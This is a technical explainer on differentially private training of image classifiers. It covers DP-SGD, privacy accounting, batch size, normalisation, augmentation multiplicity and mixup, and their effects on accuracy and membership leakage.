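# Recovering accuracy in differentially private image classifiers: augmentation, weight averaging and regularisation, and their effects on membership leakage and subgroup bias

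## What is differentially private training, and why does it cost accuracy?

Differentially private training fits a machine learning model so that the finished model depends only slightly on any one training example. In image classification, the examples are labelled images and the model is a neural network, a function with up to many millions of adjustable numbers (its weights) that takes an image and returns a label. Ordinary training doesn't limit how much a single image can affect the weights, so an attacker can often tell whether a particular image was in the training set. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) cites work in which a powerful attacker reconstructed training images. Such leaks are a much greater concern for chest X-rays than for photographs of ships.

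Differentially private training lowers accuracy. De and colleagues used a network design that labels more than 95% of test images correctly after ordinary training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. After private training, the same design reached 81.4% under a loose privacy setting and 56.4% under a strict one.

### The guarantee

Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a randomised procedure, here the whole training run. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one image, and let A(D) be the model that comes out of training on D. The procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

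Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget, and smaller numbers mean a stronger guarantee.

If δ is ignored, no outcome of training can be more than e^ε times as probable with a given image in the training set as without it. This limit is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 2,981 at ε = 8. An attacker who initially thinks it 50% likely that your X-ray was in the training set can, after studying the model, justifiably become at most 73% confident when ε = 1. When ε = 8 the maximum is 99.97%, so the guarantee barely limits what the attacker can infer.

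These limits are worst cases, though, covering attackers who know the training method in full, have unlimited computing power and may already hold the rest of the data. Real attacks can be much less successful than the limits allow. The values of ε used in practice reflect this. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), analysts who release simple statistics usually choose ε below 1, while deep learning researchers accept values up to about 10. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2025) recommends that everyone report results at ε = 1, 3, 5 and 8 so that papers can be compared.

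The second number, δ, allows the ε limit to fail with a small probability. The usual advice is to set δ much smaller than 1/n for n training examples. Ponomareva and colleagues explain this with a worst case in which each example has a chance δ of complete exposure, so the expected number of exposed examples is δn. Papers on CIFAR-10 mostly use δ = 10⁻⁵ with 50,000 images, which gives an expected 0.5 exposed examples, and it is not clear that this is small enough. However, the Gaussian noise in private training does not fail this way, because a somewhat weaker limit still holds when the ε limit fails.

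Two details of the definition can mislead readers comparing papers. "Differ in one image" may mean that one set has an extra image or that one image replaces another, and for the same ε the guarantee is roughly twice as strong under the replacement convention. Most papers in this literature also define the guarantee per image, so a patient who contributed twenty scans gets much less protection than the stated ε suggests.

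### DP-SGD, step by step

Neural networks ordinarily learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step the algorithm takes a small batch of images and computes the gradient of the loss, a vector with one entry per weight that gives the direction in which the errors grow fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. DP-SGD is the private version, in the form that Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, gave it. Its update is

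wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η / B) · ( Σᵢ clip(gᵢ) + σC·ξ ), with clip(g) = g · min(1, C / ‖g‖).

In the training step below, w denotes the weights, η the learning rate, B the batch size, gᵢ the gradient of image i and ξ a vector of independent standard Gaussian random numbers.

1. Sample a batch. Each of the N training images enters independently with probability q = B/N, so the batch holds B images on average.
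2. Compute a separate gradient for every image in the batch. Ordinary SGD needs only the average, which is cheaper.
3. Clip each gradient to the clipping norm C. A gradient longer than C shrinks to length C and keeps its direction; a shorter one stays as it is.
4. Add the clipped gradients together.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier.
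6. Divide by B and take the step.

Clipping limits sensitivity, the most that one training example can change the summed gradient. A strange or mislabelled image can produce an enormous gradient, and without clipping there is no limit on how much it can change the sum. Clipping ensures that adding or removing an image changes the sum by at most C, so noise proportional to C can hide that change. For a single noisy release, the classical formula for ε below 1 requires σ of at least √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, which is about 4.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε just under 1.

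Training releases thousands of noisy sums, however, and two properties of differential privacy let us analyse them together. The first is that post-processing, meaning any computation on an already private output, causes no further privacy loss. The weight update is post-processing of the noisy gradient, and so is anything an attacker later does with the finished model. The second is composition, the rule that privacy losses accumulate when a procedure uses the data repeatedly. In its simplest form, the ε values add up, and so do the δ values.

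Simply adding up the ε of each step greatly overstates the total, so DP-SGD needs a privacy accountant, a program that computes a tighter bound. The accountant of Abadi and colleagues tracks the privacy loss, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the definition, which is random because the noise is random. It bounds the moments of the privacy loss at each step, adds these bounds across steps and converts the sum into an (ε, δ) pair. It also accounts for the random sampling of batches, which lowers the total because a step reveals nothing about images outside its batch. With σ = 4, q = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the accountant gives ε = 1.26 for 10,000 steps, where the best earlier general theorem gave 9.34. For 40,000 steps, the figures are 2.55 and 24.22.

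In those numbers, four times as many steps roughly doubled ε. The same calculation can be run in reverse to set the length of training. Once the researcher has chosen the budget, the batch size and σ, the accountant gives the number of steps that will use up the budget, and training must stop there. In one series of CIFAR-10 runs with batches of 4,096, De and colleagues took 2,468 steps with σ = 3 at ε = 8, and 875 steps with σ = 10 at ε = 1.

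The resulting ε is slightly less reliable than its decimal places suggest. The accountant assumes random sampling, as in step 1, but most code, including theirs, shuffles the data and goes through it in order, and they knew of no tight accounting for shuffled batches. The stated ε also excludes the privacy loss from trying many settings on the same private data and picking the best, as they acknowledge.

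### Where the accuracy goes

Noise is the most obvious cause of lost accuracy. It makes every step erratic, although it averages to zero. Its total length grows with the square root of the number of weights. For a network with one million weights, C = 1 and σ = 3, the noise vector is about 3,000 long. The sum of 4,096 clipped gradients can be at most 4,096 long, and only if they all point in exactly the same direction, which never happens. At σ = 10 the noise is more than twice as long as the largest possible signal. Training still works because the noise in successive steps is independent and partly cancels, while the signal accumulates. Because of this arithmetic, several researchers expected large networks to do badly under DP-SGD, but De and colleagues showed otherwise.

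Clipping shortens large gradients and leaves small ones unchanged, so the average of the clipped gradients may differ systematically from the true average. Unlike noise, this bias does not average out over steps. A toy example shows the trade-off between bias and noise. Suppose a model has one weight and a batch has ten images, nine with gradient −1 and one unusual image with gradient +12. The true sum is +3. With σ = 3, different values of C give these results:

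| Clipping norm C | Sum of clipped gradients | Noise standard deviation (σC) | Size of sum ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −4 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 | −8 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | −5 | 12 | 0.4 |
| 12 | +3 | 36 | 0.08 |

Only C = 12 gives the right answer on average, and there the noise is twelve times the signal. At C = 1 the signal stands out clearly from the noise but has the wrong sign, because clipping has removed most of the influence of the one image whose gradient pointed the other way. Such an image may well come from a rare subgroup, which is one reason to check private models for bias. Lowering C below 1 leaves the sign and the signal-to-noise ratio unchanged, because every gradient is already clipped and signal and noise shrink together.

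Real training shows the same plateau. De and colleagues note earlier findings that a wide range of clipping norms works almost equally well, provided that C is small enough and the learning rate is adjusted to match. They take this as a sign that reducing noise matters more than avoiding clipping bias, and they fix C = 1 throughout. Their inference seems reasonable, because small values of C would probably do noticeably worse if the bias were the main problem. Abadi and colleagues had suggested setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients in practice.

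The third loss comes from the cap on the number of steps. In ordinary training, more steps almost always raise accuracy on the training images, but under a fixed privacy budget, more steps require more noise in each. De and colleagues traced this trade-off at ε = 8 with batches of 4,096 and found the best validation accuracy at σ of about 3 and about 2,500 steps. On either side of that point, both validation and training accuracy were lower. Private models at these budgets therefore lose accuracy mainly because they fail to learn the training set. Many remedies make each noisy step more effective. The simplest is a larger batch, which spreads the same noise over more images.

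### Two different gaps

Papers in this field use the word "gap" for two quantities that can move in opposite directions. The generalisation gap, which measures overfitting, is a model's accuracy on its training images minus its accuracy on unseen images. The other gap is the accuracy lost to private training, which is the test accuracy of the best non-private model minus that of the private model.

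Suppose the best non-private model scores 100% on its training images and 95% on the test set, while a private model scores 82% and 80%. The generalisation gap, between training and test accuracy, is 5 points for the non-private model and 2 points for the private one. The privacy gap, between the two models' test accuracies, is 15 points. If a better training recipe lifts the private model to 87% and 84%, its generalisation gap grows to 3 points, but the privacy gap falls to 11. A claim that a method "narrows the gap" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies which gap. These figures are invented, but they are not far from those researchers have measured on CIFAR-10.

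### Why privacy limits overfitting, and where the theory gives out

Differential privacy limits overfitting, which is when a model does better on images it has seen than on images it has not. Suppose one model is trained on a set containing image x, and another on the same set with x replaced by a fresh image from the same source. If an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, differential privacy ensures that the two models' expected errors on x differ by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. Averaged over all the training images, the first model's expected error is the expected training error, and the second's is the expected error on unseen images. The expected generalisation gap, which is the difference between the two, therefore has the same bound. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) set out this argument in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* and describe it as folklore.

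The result is useful for small ε. At ε = 0.1, the gap cannot exceed about 10.5 percentage points on average. Above ε = 0.69, the bound exceeds 100 points, the largest possible gap between two accuracies, so it no longer limits the gap. At ε = 8, the bound is about 298,000 points.

Part of the trouble is that the bound is crude. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness*, expect it to be loose because it has to hold for every differentially private algorithm. A sharper bound comes from membership inference attacks, which try to tell from a model whether a given example was in its training set. An attack's advantage is the rate at which it correctly flags members minus the rate at which it wrongly flags non-members. De and colleagues list the largest advantage that the guarantee permits: 0.46 at ε =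 1, 0.76 at ε = 2, 0.96 at ε = 4 and 1.00 at ε = 8. The same limits apply to the expected generalisation gap when neighbouring datasets differ by a swap, because both quantities depend on how far apart the two distributions of trained models can be. Even in this sharper form, the guarantee excludes extreme overfitting at ε = 1 but practically nothing at ε = 8.

Bounds that hold with high probability, rather than only on average, require stricter conditions. To keep the gap within a tolerance τ, a theorem of Dwork and colleagues requires ε of at most τ/4. For a tolerance of 10 points with 95% confidence, that means ε = 0.025 and a δ of about 10⁻⁸⁸. Later work, most notably *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (Jung, Ligett and colleagues, 2019), relaxed the requirement on δ and improved the constants, but the useful range of ε stayed small. A bound in *Tighter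 Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) applies only up to ε = 0.5. The simplest information-theoretic argument, given in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024), can guarantee generalisation for an ε-private algorithm only if ε shrinks as the dataset grows. Image classifiers trained at ε = 8 are far from meeting these conditions, and De and colleagues call even the best bounds they know "vacuous in our setting".

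Private models overfit little in practice. Abadi and colleagues found only a small difference between training and test accuracy on handwritten digits, while in non-private training the difference grew with every pass through the data. At ε = 8, no theorem guarantees a small difference; it is an observation about short, noisy training runs. A change to the training recipe could alter it without changing ε, so researchers have to measure overfitting and leakage for each technique.

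### Measures and datasets

Researchers usually score membership attacks by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. AUC is the probability that the attack scores a random member of the training set above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. Researchers also use AUC for medical classifiers, where it is the probability that a random patient with the disease scores above a random patient without it.

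Subgroup disparity is the difference in a model's performance between groups of people or images, such as women and men. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025) computes it for accuracy, AUC and several error rates. The disparity can be small on one of these measures and large on another.

Most of the accuracy results come from three public datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels in colour, in ten classes such as ships, cats and dogs. CIFAR-100 has the same size and format but 100 classes, which leaves only 500 training images per class and makes private training much harder. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images of everyday objects in 1,000 classes. Mokhtari and colleagues recommend keeping CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as tests of private training from scratch, because the long record of non-private results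 on both makes it easy to see how much accuracy private training loses. They also doubt that progress on such photographs carries over to the medical images for which people want privacy.

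## Why do normalisation and batch size come first?

The benefits of data augmentation, weight averaging and other refinements to private training depend on normalisation, which keeps the network's internal signals at a workable scale, and on batch size, the number of images that contribute to each noisy step. A poor choice of either can cancel a refinement's benefit completely. In *TAN Without a Burn*, Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022) tried two positions for the normalisation layers in a network trained on CIFAR-10, and data augmentation raised accuracy with only one of them.

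### Normalising one image at a time

An image classifier passes each image through a stack of layers. Each layer produces channels, each a grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned pattern appears at each place in the image. In a deep network, these numbers can grow or shrink from layer to layer until training fails. The usual remedy is batch normalisation, which subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both calculated over all the images in the batch.

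Suppose three images have the values 1, 2 and 3 in some channel. Batch normalisation turns these into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Adding a fourth image with the value 10 to the batch changes the first three results to −0.85, −0.57 and −0.28. The new image changes what the network computes for the other three images, and therefore their gradients too.

Batch normalisation breaks the privacy argument for DP-SGD, which assumes that a new image adds one gradient of length at most C and leaves the others unchanged. With batch normalisation, the new image can also change each of the other gradients, by up to 2C if a gradient reverses direction. In a batch of 4,096, the sum could therefore change by as much as 8,191C, but the noise is only large enough to hide a change of C. Batch normalisation also stores running averages of its means and standard deviations for use at test time, and these would enter the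 finished model without noise.

De and colleagues use group normalisation instead, as several earlier teams had. It divides the channels of a single image into groups and normalises each group separately:

ĥ = (h − m) / s,

where h is any value in the group, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of that group's values for that image. They use 16 groups everywhere, so a layer with 256 channels has 16 channels to a group. No other image appears in the formula, so the sensitivity is C again. The change took a 40-layer network from about 51% to 66% validation accuracy at ε = 8.

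The position of these layers also matters. A residual network consists of blocks that compute x + f(x). A skip path carries the input x unchanged, while the residual branch f contains the convolutions (layers that slide small learned filters over the image). If f's output has the same variance as its input at the start of training, each block doubles the variance, and the 18 blocks of the 40-layer network multiply it by about 262,000. If f begins with a normalisation layer, each branch adds only about 1 to the variance, which grows from 1 to about 19. The last branch then supplies only a nineteenth of the total, so its block barely changes its input at first, and such networks are easy to train.

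A normalisation layer on the main path, after the addition, would halve the share of everything that came before at each block, until the original signal made up one part in 262,000. This is, in simplified form, why De and colleagues call placement on the residual branch crucial. For the full argument, they refer to an earlier analysis by two of the team.

The order of operations within the branch also affects accuracy. The common order is convolution, normalisation, then ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero. Sander and colleagues moved normalisation after the ReLU, an idea from non-private research. With batches of 4,096 and σ = 3, the new order was clearly more accurate, and only the new order benefited from augmentation.

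### Weight standardisation

Weight standardisation controls the scale of the signals through the weights. Let row i of a convolution's weight matrix hold the k weights that feed output channel i. For a 3-by-3 filter over 64 channels, k is 576. The network replaces each weight by

Ŵᵢⱼ = (Wᵢⱼ − mᵢ) / (sᵢ√k),

where mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the row. A row of 1, 3, 5 and 7 becomes −0.67, −0.22, 0.22 and 0.67. Its mean is now zero and its squares add up to one. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the output has variance 1 as well. The zero mean helps because ReLU outputs are never negative and so share a positive offset, which a zero-mean row cancels.

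Weight standardisation uses only the weights, not the images, so it causes no privacy loss. The network applies it at every step, and the gradients pass through it to the underlying W. De and colleagues gained about one point of accuracy from it on CIFAR-10 and found it most useful with large batches. On ImageNet they trained a residual network without normalisation layers, which relies partly on weight standardisation to keep its signals in range.

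### How much noise a larger batch removes

DP-SGD divides the noisy sum by the batch size B, so each entry of the averaged gradient has noise with standard deviation σC/B. For a network with p weights, the noise vector has a length of about σC√p/B.

Take WRN-16-4, the smaller of the two networks that De and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10. It has 16 layers, each four times as wide as in the basic design. A layer-by-layer count of the standard version gives 2,748,890 weights, whose square root is about 1,658. With C = 1 and σ = 3:

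| Batch size | Length of noise vector | Greatest possible length of averaged gradient | Noise along any one direction (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.21 | 1 | 0.0007 |
| 256 | 19.4 | 1 | 0.012 |

Even at a batch size of 4,096, the noise vector is longer than the averaged gradient can ever be. The last column is more encouraging because the noise spreads over 2.7 million directions, and only the component along the gradient can cancel progress in that direction. The rest moves the weights perpendicular to the gradient, which does harm, but much less than the vectors' lengths would lead one to expect. This is probably partly why large networks do better under DP-SGD than many researchers expected.

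An image has a 0.5% chance of entering each batch of 256, against 8.2% for a batch of 4,096. Each step with the smaller batch therefore uses much less of the privacy budget, which allows many more steps, so the smaller batch is not sixteen times worse.

### Why the settings have to move together

The accountant computes ε from σ, the sampling rate q = B/N and the number of steps T. Changing only the batch size between two runs therefore changes ε, so the runs are no longer comparable. A fair test holds ε fixed and retunes σ, T and the learning rate at each batch size.

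De and colleagues trained WRN-16-4 at ε = 8 with batch sizes from 256 to 16,384. Validation accuracy rose across the whole range, by about 8 points in total. In non-private training with a fixed number of passes through the data, however, larger batches usually leave test accuracy unchanged or lower it.

As the batch grew, the best number of steps fell quickly and then levelled off. Beyond that point, doubling the batch doubles the computation. The best learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size and stopped rising at about the same point. For researchers with limited computing power, the recommended batch size on this dataset is around 2,048.

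### The total amount of noise

Sander and colleagues found a simple rule behind these trade-offs. Over T steps, one image contributes at most TC/N to the averaged gradients in expectation. The noise over the same steps has a standard deviation of √T·σC/B in any one direction. The squared ratio of the two is q²T/σ². They define

r² = q²T / (2σ²)

and call 1/r the total amount of noise, or TAN. When σ is above about 2, the budget depends almost entirely on r:

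ε ≈ r² + 2r·√(ln(1/δ)).

The formula comes from Rényi accounting, which measures the distance between two output distributions using an order α that the analyst can choose. With enough noise, each step adds about αq²/(2σ²) to the bound on this distance, so T steps add αr². Converting the total into an (ε, δ) guarantee adds ln(1/δ)/(α − 1), and the best choice of α gives the formula. For the WRN-16-4 runs of De and colleagues, the formula gives ε values of 7.4 and 1.2, where their accountant gave 8 and 1. This is accurate enough for quick estimates, but Sander and colleagues use a full accountant for the values they report.

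The rule implies that multiplying the batch size and σ by the same factor should leave T almost unchanged. The settings that De and colleagues had already published fit this well:

| ε | σ at batch 4,096 | Steps | σ at batch 16,384 | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 875 | 40 | 906 |
| 2 | 6 | 1,125 | 24 | 1,156 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,687 | 16 | 1,765 |
| 6 | 3 | 1,843 | 12 | 2,007 |

Below σ = 2 the rule fails and ε rises steeply. Sander and colleagues call this the "privacy wall", and they find no meaningful guarantee below σ = 0.5. The wall explains most of the benefit of large batches. To match the noise level of the 4,096 run in the same number of steps, a batch of 256 would need σ of about 0.19, far below 2. With σ = 3, the smaller batch would stay within the privacy budget, but it would need about 630,000 steps and sixteen times the computation to reach the same total signal-to-noise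 ratio. A large batch keeps σ above 2 in a run of practical length. Once σ is above 2, the rule predicts little gain from increasing the batch size further, although De and colleagues still measured some improvement up to 16,384.

The same arithmetic lets researchers tune settings with much less compute. If they divide the batch size and σ by the same factor and keep T fixed, the noise in the averaged gradient doesn't change, so training behaves much as before. The smaller run has no useful privacy guarantee and is used only to choose the settings for one full-size run.

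On ImageNet, Sander and colleagues replaced batches of 16,384 and σ = 2.5 with batches of 128 and σ of about 0.02. This shortened a run from four days on 32 graphics processors to less than a day on one. Small-batch runs somewhat overstated the final accuracy on ImageNet, but hardly at all on CIFAR-10. More importantly for tuning, the best settings were the same at every small batch size they tried.

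Those settings gave 36.1% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8. After a further small-scale search, Sander and colleagues used a quarter of the steps and twice the batch size, which gave 39.2%. They report a gain of 9 points over their own reproduction of the earlier recipe, which reached 30.2%. De and colleagues had reported 32.4%, so the gain over the published figure is just under 7 points. Like De and colleagues, they leave tuning runs out of the privacy budget. They acknowledge that their method is unusable where non-private training on the sensitive data is not allowed, even for tuning.

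The rule also puts a value on extra data. With B, σ and T fixed, doubling the number of images halves q, and so roughly halves ε. In their CIFAR-10 runs without augmentation, 25,000 images gave 71.1% at ε = 13.7, and 50,000 gave 74.0% at ε = 7.1. (They list ε = 7.3 for 40,000 images, which is probably a misprint, since the rule implies about 9.)

### Is the stated ε correct?

Privacy accounting assumes Poisson sampling, in which each image is included in a batch independently at random, but most code shuffles the data instead. The difference in privacy can be large. *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) constructs a bad case for shuffling, in which the target image contributes +1 to its batch's sum and all the other images contribute −1. Because the batches have a fixed size, an attacker knows what each sum should be without the target and can look for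 the one that stands out.

For one pass of 10,000 steps at σ = 0.5, Poisson accounting gives ε below 1.96, but the true value with shuffling is above 10.99, practically the same as without shuffling. At σ = 1.3, the figures are 0.031 with Poisson accounting and 0.26 with shuffling.

Image classifiers mostly use larger σ and far fewer batches per pass, so these ratios don't transfer directly. Shuffling is never less private than taking the images in a fixed order, so the ε for fixed order is an upper bound on the ε for shuffling. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact formula for fixed order over many passes. For the WRN-16-4 run with a stated ε of 8, which made about 202 passes at σ = 3, the formula gives about 31, and the true value could be anywhere below that.

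Audits suggest that the true ε is nearer 8. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (*To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, 2024) trained models repeatedly with and without a target record, and converted an attacker's error rates into a lower bound on the true ε. For a small classifier of clothing images with a claimed ε of 1, they measured 3.46 with batches of 100 but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. With ordinary shuffling, the measured ε was at most four times the claimed value. Forming the batches first and then shuffling only their order was worse, with a measured ε of 1.00 against a claimed 0.1. Because these measurements are only lower bounds, the result for large batches does not rule out a violation and is only mildly reassuring.

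Researchers could probably reach the published accuracies at the published ε by sampling correctly. In *Scalable DP-SGD*, models trained with Poisson sampling did about as well as models trained with shuffling at the same σ, though the data were 46 million ad-click records and the result may not carry over to images. Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, but modern hardware works best with batches of equal size. The Google team therefore set a maximum size, filled short batches with dummy examples of zero weight and trimmed the rare batch that was too large. They added a small amount to δ to account for the trimming.

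Poisson sampling makes the batch size vary, so a divisor must be chosen for the noisy sum. Dividing by the actual size can leak membership, because that size depends on whether the target image is in the batch. The standard advice is to divide by the expected size instead. According to Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, even this can leak if the code computes the expected size from the actual number of training images. One extra image then changes the divisor, which rescales the noise in every entry of the gradient by the same tiny factor.

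A single entry gives almost no information about that factor, but millions of entries together give more. For WRN-16-4 and 50,000 images, the noise changes by one part in 50,000. An attacker who could subtract the contributions of all the other images could measure the noise to about one part in 2,300 in one step, and to about one part in 116,000 over 2,468 steps. The guarantee therefore weakens as the network grows, which is impossible under the usual analysis.

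Wang and colleagues audited four implementations and found leakage above the stated guarantee in all four, though only for a single training step on four or five images. For 60,000 images, they calculated that dividing by the expected batch size gives a noticeably weaker guarantee per step than the usual analysis implies. For the actual batch size, their bound stayed close to the usual guarantee, but that bound only limits how strong the guarantee can be, so it doesn't show that dividing by the actual size is safe.

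The remedy is to fix the divisor in advance, for example at 4,096, and use it whatever the size of the dataset. Neighbouring datasets then share one divisor, and the division is post-processing. De and colleagues divide by a fixed batch size, so this problem doesn't affect their results. Sander and colleagues used Opacus, Meta's library for private training. Wang and colleagues found that different versions of Opacus divide by the actual batch size, the expected size or the expected size rounded down, so the exact ε of Sander and colleagues' ImageNet result may depend on the version.

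## How can data augmentation be used without spending more privacy?

Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its images. On CIFAR-10 the usual alterations are a random horizontal flip and a random crop. The crop pads the image with four extra pixels on each side and cuts out a window of the original size, which shifts the picture by up to four pixels. With 81 possible windows and two orientations, each image has 162 slightly different versions, all with the same label. Ordinary training uses one newly altered copy each time an image appears in a batch, which makes it harder for the network to memorise exact pixels.

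When De and colleagues used ordinary data augmentation with DP-SGD, both training and validation accuracy fell. They attribute this to variance. The gradient of an altered copy differs partly at random from that of the original, so each step is more erratic and training needs more steps to reduce the loss. Non-private training can take those extra steps, but private training has to stop when its privacy budget runs out. Augmentation usually helps by reducing overfitting, but this matters little when a model has barely learned its training images.

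Their remedy is to use several altered copies of the same image in one step. They call the number of copies, K, the augmentation multiplicity. With K = 16, validation accuracy on their 40-layer network rose by about 7 points.

### Average first, then clip

The new update differs from DP-SGD only inside the clipping function:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (η / B) · ( Σᵢ clip( (1/K) Σₖ gᵢₖ ) + σC·ξ ),

where gᵢₖ is the gradient of the k-th altered copy of image i. For each image in the batch, the program makes K copies, computes their gradients, averages them and clips the average to length C.

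Suppose K = 2, C = 1, and the two copies have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their average is (1.5, 2), which has length 2.5. Clipping divides the average by 2.5 and gives (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

The alternative is to treat each copy as a separate example and clip its gradient separately. The two gradients become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which add (1, 1) to the sum, a vector of length 1.41. If they had pointed the same way, the length would have been 2. In general, K separately clipped copies can change the sum by up to KC, so the noise has to be K times as large. With K = 16 and σ = 3, its standard deviation would be 48C instead of 3C.

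Clipping each copy's gradient before averaging over the K copies would also keep the change within C. But in the example this gives (0.5, 0.5), which has length only 0.71, while the noise stays the same. Averaging first and then clipping gives the maximum length, C, whenever the average is at least that long.

To prove that sensitivity stays at C, let D′ be the training set D with one extra image x. Fix every random choice that doesn't involve x, namely which other images enter the batch and how the program alters them. These choices have the same probabilities for D and D′, because the alterations of one image don't depend on any other image.

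1. If x is not in the batch, the two sums are equal.
2. If x is in the batch, every other image adds the same clipped average to both sums, so these terms cancel in the difference.
3. What remains is clip(v), where v is the average gradient of the K copies of x.
4. A clipped vector is never longer than C, whatever v is. The sums therefore differ by at most C, however many copies there are.

None of the accountant's inputs depends on K, so ε is the same for one copy as for 32.

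The order of operations matters because the simplest way to augment a dataset is to save the altered copies as extra training examples. Removing one photograph then removes K examples. If δ is ignored, the standard rule for groups multiplies ε by the group's size, so saving 16 copies of each photograph would raise a stated ε of 8 to 128.

### Why averaging helps

Before clipping, the variance of one image's contribution has two parts: V₁, from differences between images, and V₂, from differences between altered copies of the same image. Averaging K copies gives a variance of

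V₁ + V₂/K.

Sixteen copies remove 94% of V₂. Another sixteen would remove only 3% more.

Averaging gradients over augmented copies of an image helps more with clipping than it would in ordinary training. Suppose the copies' gradients share a component of length 3, and each copy adds a random deviation of length 6 at right angles to it. A single copy's gradient is 6.7 long, and after clipping to length 1, its component in the shared direction is only 0.45. Averaging 16 copies shrinks the deviation to about 1.5. The averaged gradient is about 3.35 long, and after clipping, its component in the shared direction is 0.89. The privacy noise hasn't changed, so the useful signal is twice as strong relative to it.

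This explains why 16 copies are better than one, but not why they are better than the unaltered image, for which V₂ is zero. *Differentially Private Diffusion Models* (2022), a paper on image generators, points out that averaging over altered copies provably lowers the variance only of the augmented loss, which is noisier than the original loss to begin with. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from the greater variety of training pictures. Averaging could also bring the variance below its unaugmented level if, say, mirrored photographs are as typical as the originals, though nothing guarantees this. Training accuracy rose along with validation accuracy in the experiments of De and colleagues, so the benefit isn't only due to less overfitting.

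### How many copies, and at what cost

De and colleagues varied K from 2 to 32 on WRN-16-4, with batches of 4,096 and ε = 8. Accuracy rose with K and ended well above the result without augmentation. In *DP-Mix*, Bao, Pittaluga and colleagues (2023) tested K from 16 to 36 and found no gain from increasing it. Accuracy was 78.8% at K = 16, 78.5% at 24, 78.4% at 32 and 78.6% at 36, with standard deviations of about half a point.

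The two teams used different software, which may matter. In *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) report a difference of 1 to 2 points between the two versions of this training recipe. Since the variance formula also predicts little benefit beyond 16 copies, K = 16 seems a sensible maximum.

The kind of alteration matters too. On ImageNet, Sander and colleagues compared three sets of alterations, using up to 16 copies of each image. Eight copies with mild changes (a crop near the centre, a flip and some jitter) worked best, adding 2.3 to 3.0 points in their small-batch runs. The harsher sets included crops as small as 8% of the picture, greyscale conversion and blurring. Altering the test images as well and taking a majority vote over the model's answers added another 0.4 to 1.1 points. The vote is post-processing,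 so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee, but they left it out of their headline result to keep the comparison with earlier work fair.

A large K increases computing time. WRN-16-4 with K = 16 processes 65,536 augmented images per step, and each training image about 3,200 times over a full run at ε = 8. The largest CIFAR-10 runs, with batches of 16,384 and K = 32, process 524,288 augmented images per step. Memory is less of a problem because the average of K gradients equals the gradient of the average loss, so the program needs to hold only one gradient per training image.

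DP-SGD is slow even without the extra copies. De and colleagues found that a DP-SGD update of their ImageNet network took about nine times as long as an ordinary one. They used only four copies of each image when training on ImageNet from scratch, and no augmentation when fine-tuning on it.

The review *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025) found only two studies that used even basic geometric augmentations in private training. Most of the others avoided augmentation or didn't report it. This is too little evidence to tell which augmentations, if any, help on medical images, and the review calls for controlled experiments. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) measured leakage through attacks and found no clear trend as K, the number of augmented copies of each image, changed.

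### Why blending two images costs more

Flips and crops alter one image at a time. Mixup, a popular method in ordinary training, blends two:

x = λx₀ + (1 − λ)x₁ and y = λy₀ + (1 − λ)y₁,

where x₀ and x₁ are images, y₀ and y₁ are their labels and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7, a cat and a ship become a ghostly overlay labelled 70% cat and 30% ship.

Under DP-SGD, blending images lets a private image z affect more than one term in the sum of clipped gradients. Suppose the batch contains both z and a blend of z with another image. Removing z removes both terms, and each can have norm up to C, so the sum can change by 2C. The sum can also change by 2C when training uses only blends, because without z its partner's blend becomes a different picture, whose clipped gradient can point the opposite way. The noise therefore has to double to keep the same privacy guarantee, and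 it would have to grow further if each image appeared in several blends.

Bao and colleagues tested whether mixup is good enough to make up for this. They split each batch into microbatches of two images, clipped the average gradient of each pair and doubled the noise. These are the test accuracies of WRN-16-4 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, where self-augmentation is their name for the method of De and colleagues with 16 copies:

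| Method | Each image clipped alone | Pairs clipped together |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DP-SGD | 72.5% | 49.7% |
| With mixup | not possible | 50.1% |
| With self-augmentation | 78.7% | 52.8% |

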